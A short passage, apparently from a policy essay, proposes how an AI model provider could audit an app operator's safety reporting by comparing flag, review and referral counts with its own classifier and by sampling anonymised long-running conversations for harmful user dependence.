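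Four totals would be more informative: how many people the operator's system flagged, how many cases a person reviewed, how many the reviewer confirmed and how many users received a referral. The provider could then run its own classifier on the same app's traffic for a week. If it flagged about 1,100 people and the operator had flagged 12, the operator would need to explain the difference. The provider would need stable identifiers to count people instead of messages, so the totals would be most useful if the operator sent at least those identifiers too.

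This kind of check is less useful for dependence, because the provider's own estimate of it would be poor. An auditor could instead read conversations from a random sample of the longest and most intensive relationships on the operator's app, with names removed, and see whether the operator had noticed the ones that had become harmful.
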